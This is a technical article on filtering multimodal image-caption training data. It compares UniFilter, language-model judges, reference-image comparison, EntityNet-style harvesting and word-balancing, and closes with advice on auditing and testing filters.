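Running a large multimodal model on billions of pairs takes a lot of compute, so researchers train small ones to imitate its judgments. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* describes a filter named UniFilter. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote captions for web images at four levels of quality: a good description, one with a single wrong detail, one with major errors and one unrelated to the image. A language model with half a billion parameters and an attached image encoder then learned to predict each caption's level.

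UniFilter scores 130 pairs a second, and a CLIP filter scores 128 on the same hardware. At that rate, either would take about three months to score a billion pairs on one such machine. The extra computation a language model needs is therefore no longer a strong objection to using one as a filter.

Each filter selected 30% of DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs to train a multimodal language model. The model trained on UniFilter's selection averaged 31.3% on five sets of questions about images, compared with 28.7% for the filter of Fang and colleagues and 30.4% for the best version of an older language-model filter. None of the five sets tests performance on rare names.

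UniFilter predicted the intended quality level correctly for 94.8% of held-out examples, but a single model wrote both those examples and the training captions. The good captions are all detailed and fluent, so the filter may learn to give a short product name a low score even when it is correct. An auditor can check this by comparing how often the filter wrongly rejects bare names and full sentences.

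*Trust the Model* (2025) uses a similar method with about 5,000 examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each pair from 1 to 10 and explained the rating, and a two-billion-parameter model learned from the results. Like RefineNet, this filter can inherit its teacher's mistakes.

### Do language-model judges settle the matter?

The best multimodal models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones behind most of these filters, and on ordinary prompts their judgments agree well with people's. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between Gemini 3 Flash and human ratings of 500 generated pictures. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the model's ratings of how well a picture fits its prompt had a correlation of 0.70 with people's ratings, about as high as the correlation between different people. Both papers found weaknesses in how the models judge text in images. In *ImagenWorld*,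 for example, the model rated unreadable writing too highly.

Fine visual detail is still a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each task comes in four versions. The table shows how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it got every version of a vision task right four times in a row.

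| Model | One try, all tasks | Four tries on all four versions, vision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 4.1% |

A filter usually checks each pair only once, so the first column better reflects how a filter would be used. People would also be most likely to run the smaller, cheaper models at the bottom on a large dataset. The scores understate how well the models would do on ordinary captions, because when Kelly and colleagues built the exam, they kept only tasks that at least one model had failed.

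Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%), and many of the counts were off by one. CLIP also fails on these kinds of detail, and far more often.

More reasoning doesn't help much on vision tasks. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on them only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Another November benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

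Having several judges vote helps if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In one spatial task in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question and made few errors on the other three. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

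*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), which studied a different task, shows why agreement between judges can mislead. People and models compared two images and decided which expressed a value more strongly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.55, but the best of them agreed with the human majority at only 0.30. People also agreed with each other at only 0.30, so the question was hard for everyone. People called half of the 60 pairs about equal, while the majority of models did so for only 5.

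Rare entities also remain difficult. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested how well models choose the right Wikipedia entry for a name in a text accompanied by a picture. For the rarest 5% of entities, by several measures of rarity, the best existing model's accuracy fell by between 15.4% and 39.9%. Reasoning improved accuracy significantly only when combined with a search of Wikipedia. For entities with articles in the fewest languages, the combination raised accuracy from 47.6% to 63.9%.

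A search can't help if the entity isn't in the collection being searched. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures of entities by looking up facts. It was right 74.3% of the time for entities with over 10,000 page views a month and 41.2% of the time for those with fewer than 100. In 26% of 1,200 failures, the entity was missing from the collection.

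Good language-model judges provide a better second score than most of the alternatives, but their scores aren't conclusive. They are most useful when a caption has several parts, which CLIP handles badly, and mentions familiar things. For a rare name or a small visual detail, their scores need checking against labels, just as CLIP's do.

### Giving the score something to compare with

Judges do much better when they have a correct picture for comparison. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a model compared generated pictures with reference images of the intended subject and agreed with people about the subject's identity in 98 of 100 cases. The sample is small, so the true rate could be about 93%, but the difference from the results for bare names is large. CLIP benefits too, since Ning and colleagues showed that it finds a Wikipedia entity more often from a photograph than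 from a text.

The method requires someone to collect a few reliable reference photographs of each thing and make sure that they cover its variety, including young and adult animals or the front and back of a coin. This is practical for a list of 500 beetles but not for every name on the web. The method also fails when two species look alike in photographs or when a picture shows an unusual view.

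Another option is to collect data by name. Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*, took 135,000 visible things, including many animals and plants, from WordNet and from Wikidata, a database that records how things are related. They sent 416,000 queries to image search engines, such as the name of a thing or "wolf in the snow". The resulting dataset, EntityNet, has 33 million images with their alt-texts and the database's names and descriptions. The searches cost about $10,000. They didn't use a CLIP filter because they relied on the search engines to return suitable images.

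They trained a ViT-B/32 on this data in about 55 hours on eight GPUs, and also fine-tuned a DataComp model on it. The last column shows accuracy at telling 10,000 species apart.

| ViT-B/32 trained on | ImageNet | Matching images and captions | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data | 63.4% | 49.6% | 7.4% |
| DataComp's best dataset | 69.2% | 54.0% | 12.6% |
| EntityNet | 61.5% | 37.2% | 26.1% |
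| DataComp, then EntityNet | 69.5% | 50.8% | 29.5% |
| DataComp, then only EntityNet's living things | 48.2% | 31.2% | 37.0% |

The EntityNet model recognized more than three times as many species as OpenAI's and slightly more than a far larger model trained on 5 billion pairs (25.1%). On 400 rare species whose names Ging and colleagues had removed from the training data, a slightly larger version reached 47.1%, compared with 38.1% for BioCLIP, a CLIP model built for biology. The gains came with poorer matching of whole captions, and the model specialized in living things did much worse on other subjects.

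The scoring model in the fourth row is probably the most attractive for a biological collection, although nobody seems to have tested it as a filter. The approach has limits for the rarest concepts. Ging and colleagues dropped entities with few Wikimedia pages and note that search engines often return poor results for rare names. Most medical images aren't in any public search engine, so using the same method in medicine would require access to hospital databases.

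### Balancing by words instead of scores

Researchers can also select web data without a similarity cutoff. MetaCLIP, a project at Meta, reconstructs how OpenAI chose its original training data. According to Ging and colleagues, the project collected pairs from the web, filtered them using Wikipedia and WordNet, and then balanced the result. MetaCLIP 2 extends this approach to languages other than English.

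Balancing limits how many pairs each word or title contributes. If a word occurs in 2 million captions, OpenAI's limit of 20,000 would keep 1% of them, but if a rare beetle's name occurs in 300, it would keep them all. This raises the share of rare things in the collection. Matching words against a list also takes much less computation than running an image encoder.

Balancing by words doesn't compare the text with the picture, so if half of the 300 beetle captions are attached to pictures of other beetles, those pass too. Names that aren't on the list get no protection, and a list taken from the English Wikipedia would favor English. A sensible compromise is to balance by words and then use a lenient CLIP cutoff to remove only the pairs that clearly don't belong together. This may give better training data than either step alone, but the result depends on the collection and needs testing.

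### Choosing a repair and testing it again

The choice of repair should depend on the audit's results. If matching pairs in a group score higher than mismatched ones but fall below the cutoff, a separate cutoff for that group is enough. If an unfamiliar name makes no difference to the score, the filter needs reference photographs or a scoring model that has learned the name. If false captions pass because they mention the right objects, a question-based score is the better choice. negCLIPLoss is a more direct repair for vague texts, and the masking method of T-MARS is a more direct repair for words printed in images. Averaging many CLIP-type models, as in *Mixture-of-Scores*, is less promising for rare names because most of the models may have failed to learn the same names.

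If a group's discarded pairs are mismatched, the filter is working and the captions are the problem. Rewriting the captions with a multimodal model can help, but it introduces new errors that may follow a pattern. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) studies captions that repeat the same mistake whenever a certain visual feature is present. Its method looks for these patterns in a finished dataset, without access to the model that wrote the captions. Finding them is useful because a recurring mistake does more harm in training than the same number of scattered ones, and a small random sample may contain only one or two examples of it.

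The original labels can still serve to test a repaired filter, because whether a caption matches its picture doesn't depend on the filter. But a cutoff chosen to fit 100 labelled pairs will look better on those pairs than on new ones. It is safer to choose the cutoff using half of the labels and measure the errors on the other half.

Labels show whether a filter agrees with people, but the biomedical study of RefineNet found that this can differ from whether it selects good training data. If the aim is to train a model, the final test is to train a small one on each selection and report its accuracy separately for common and rare concepts. The result may still change with scale. Yu and colleagues found that filters developed on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs gave inconsistent results on the pool of 1.28 billion, and Sieve's advantage over the plain CLIP score also disappeared on the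 larger pool.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the score is for.

| Use of the score | Advisable check |
|---|---|
| Choosing among captions for one picture | Add edited captions with one wrong detail and see whether the right one still wins. Use a question-based score if the captions differ in word order, position or negation. |
| Comparing image generators | Collect human ratings for a sample of each type of prompt. For unusual subjects, compare the pictures with reference photographs. |
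| Filtering general web data | Label 100 pairs on each side of the cutoff in every large group, then train a small model on the result. Rescore a sample with printed text masked. |
| Filtering pairs in several languages | Calculate false rejects for each language, with labellers who read it, and set separate cutoffs. |
| Building a collection of rare species or objects | Score known photographs against the full name, the general word and similar names. If the scores are close, use reference photographs. |
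| Filtering medical or scientific images | Use the score only to remove captions of the wrong kind. Have an expert check a random sample for side, severity and denied findings. |
| Checking machine-written captions | Have people or a strong multimodal model check individual statements, and look for mistakes that recur with the same visual feature. |
| Showing that new captions are better than old ones | Compare each caption's score for its own picture with its scores for similar pictures, and have people check a sample for false statements. |
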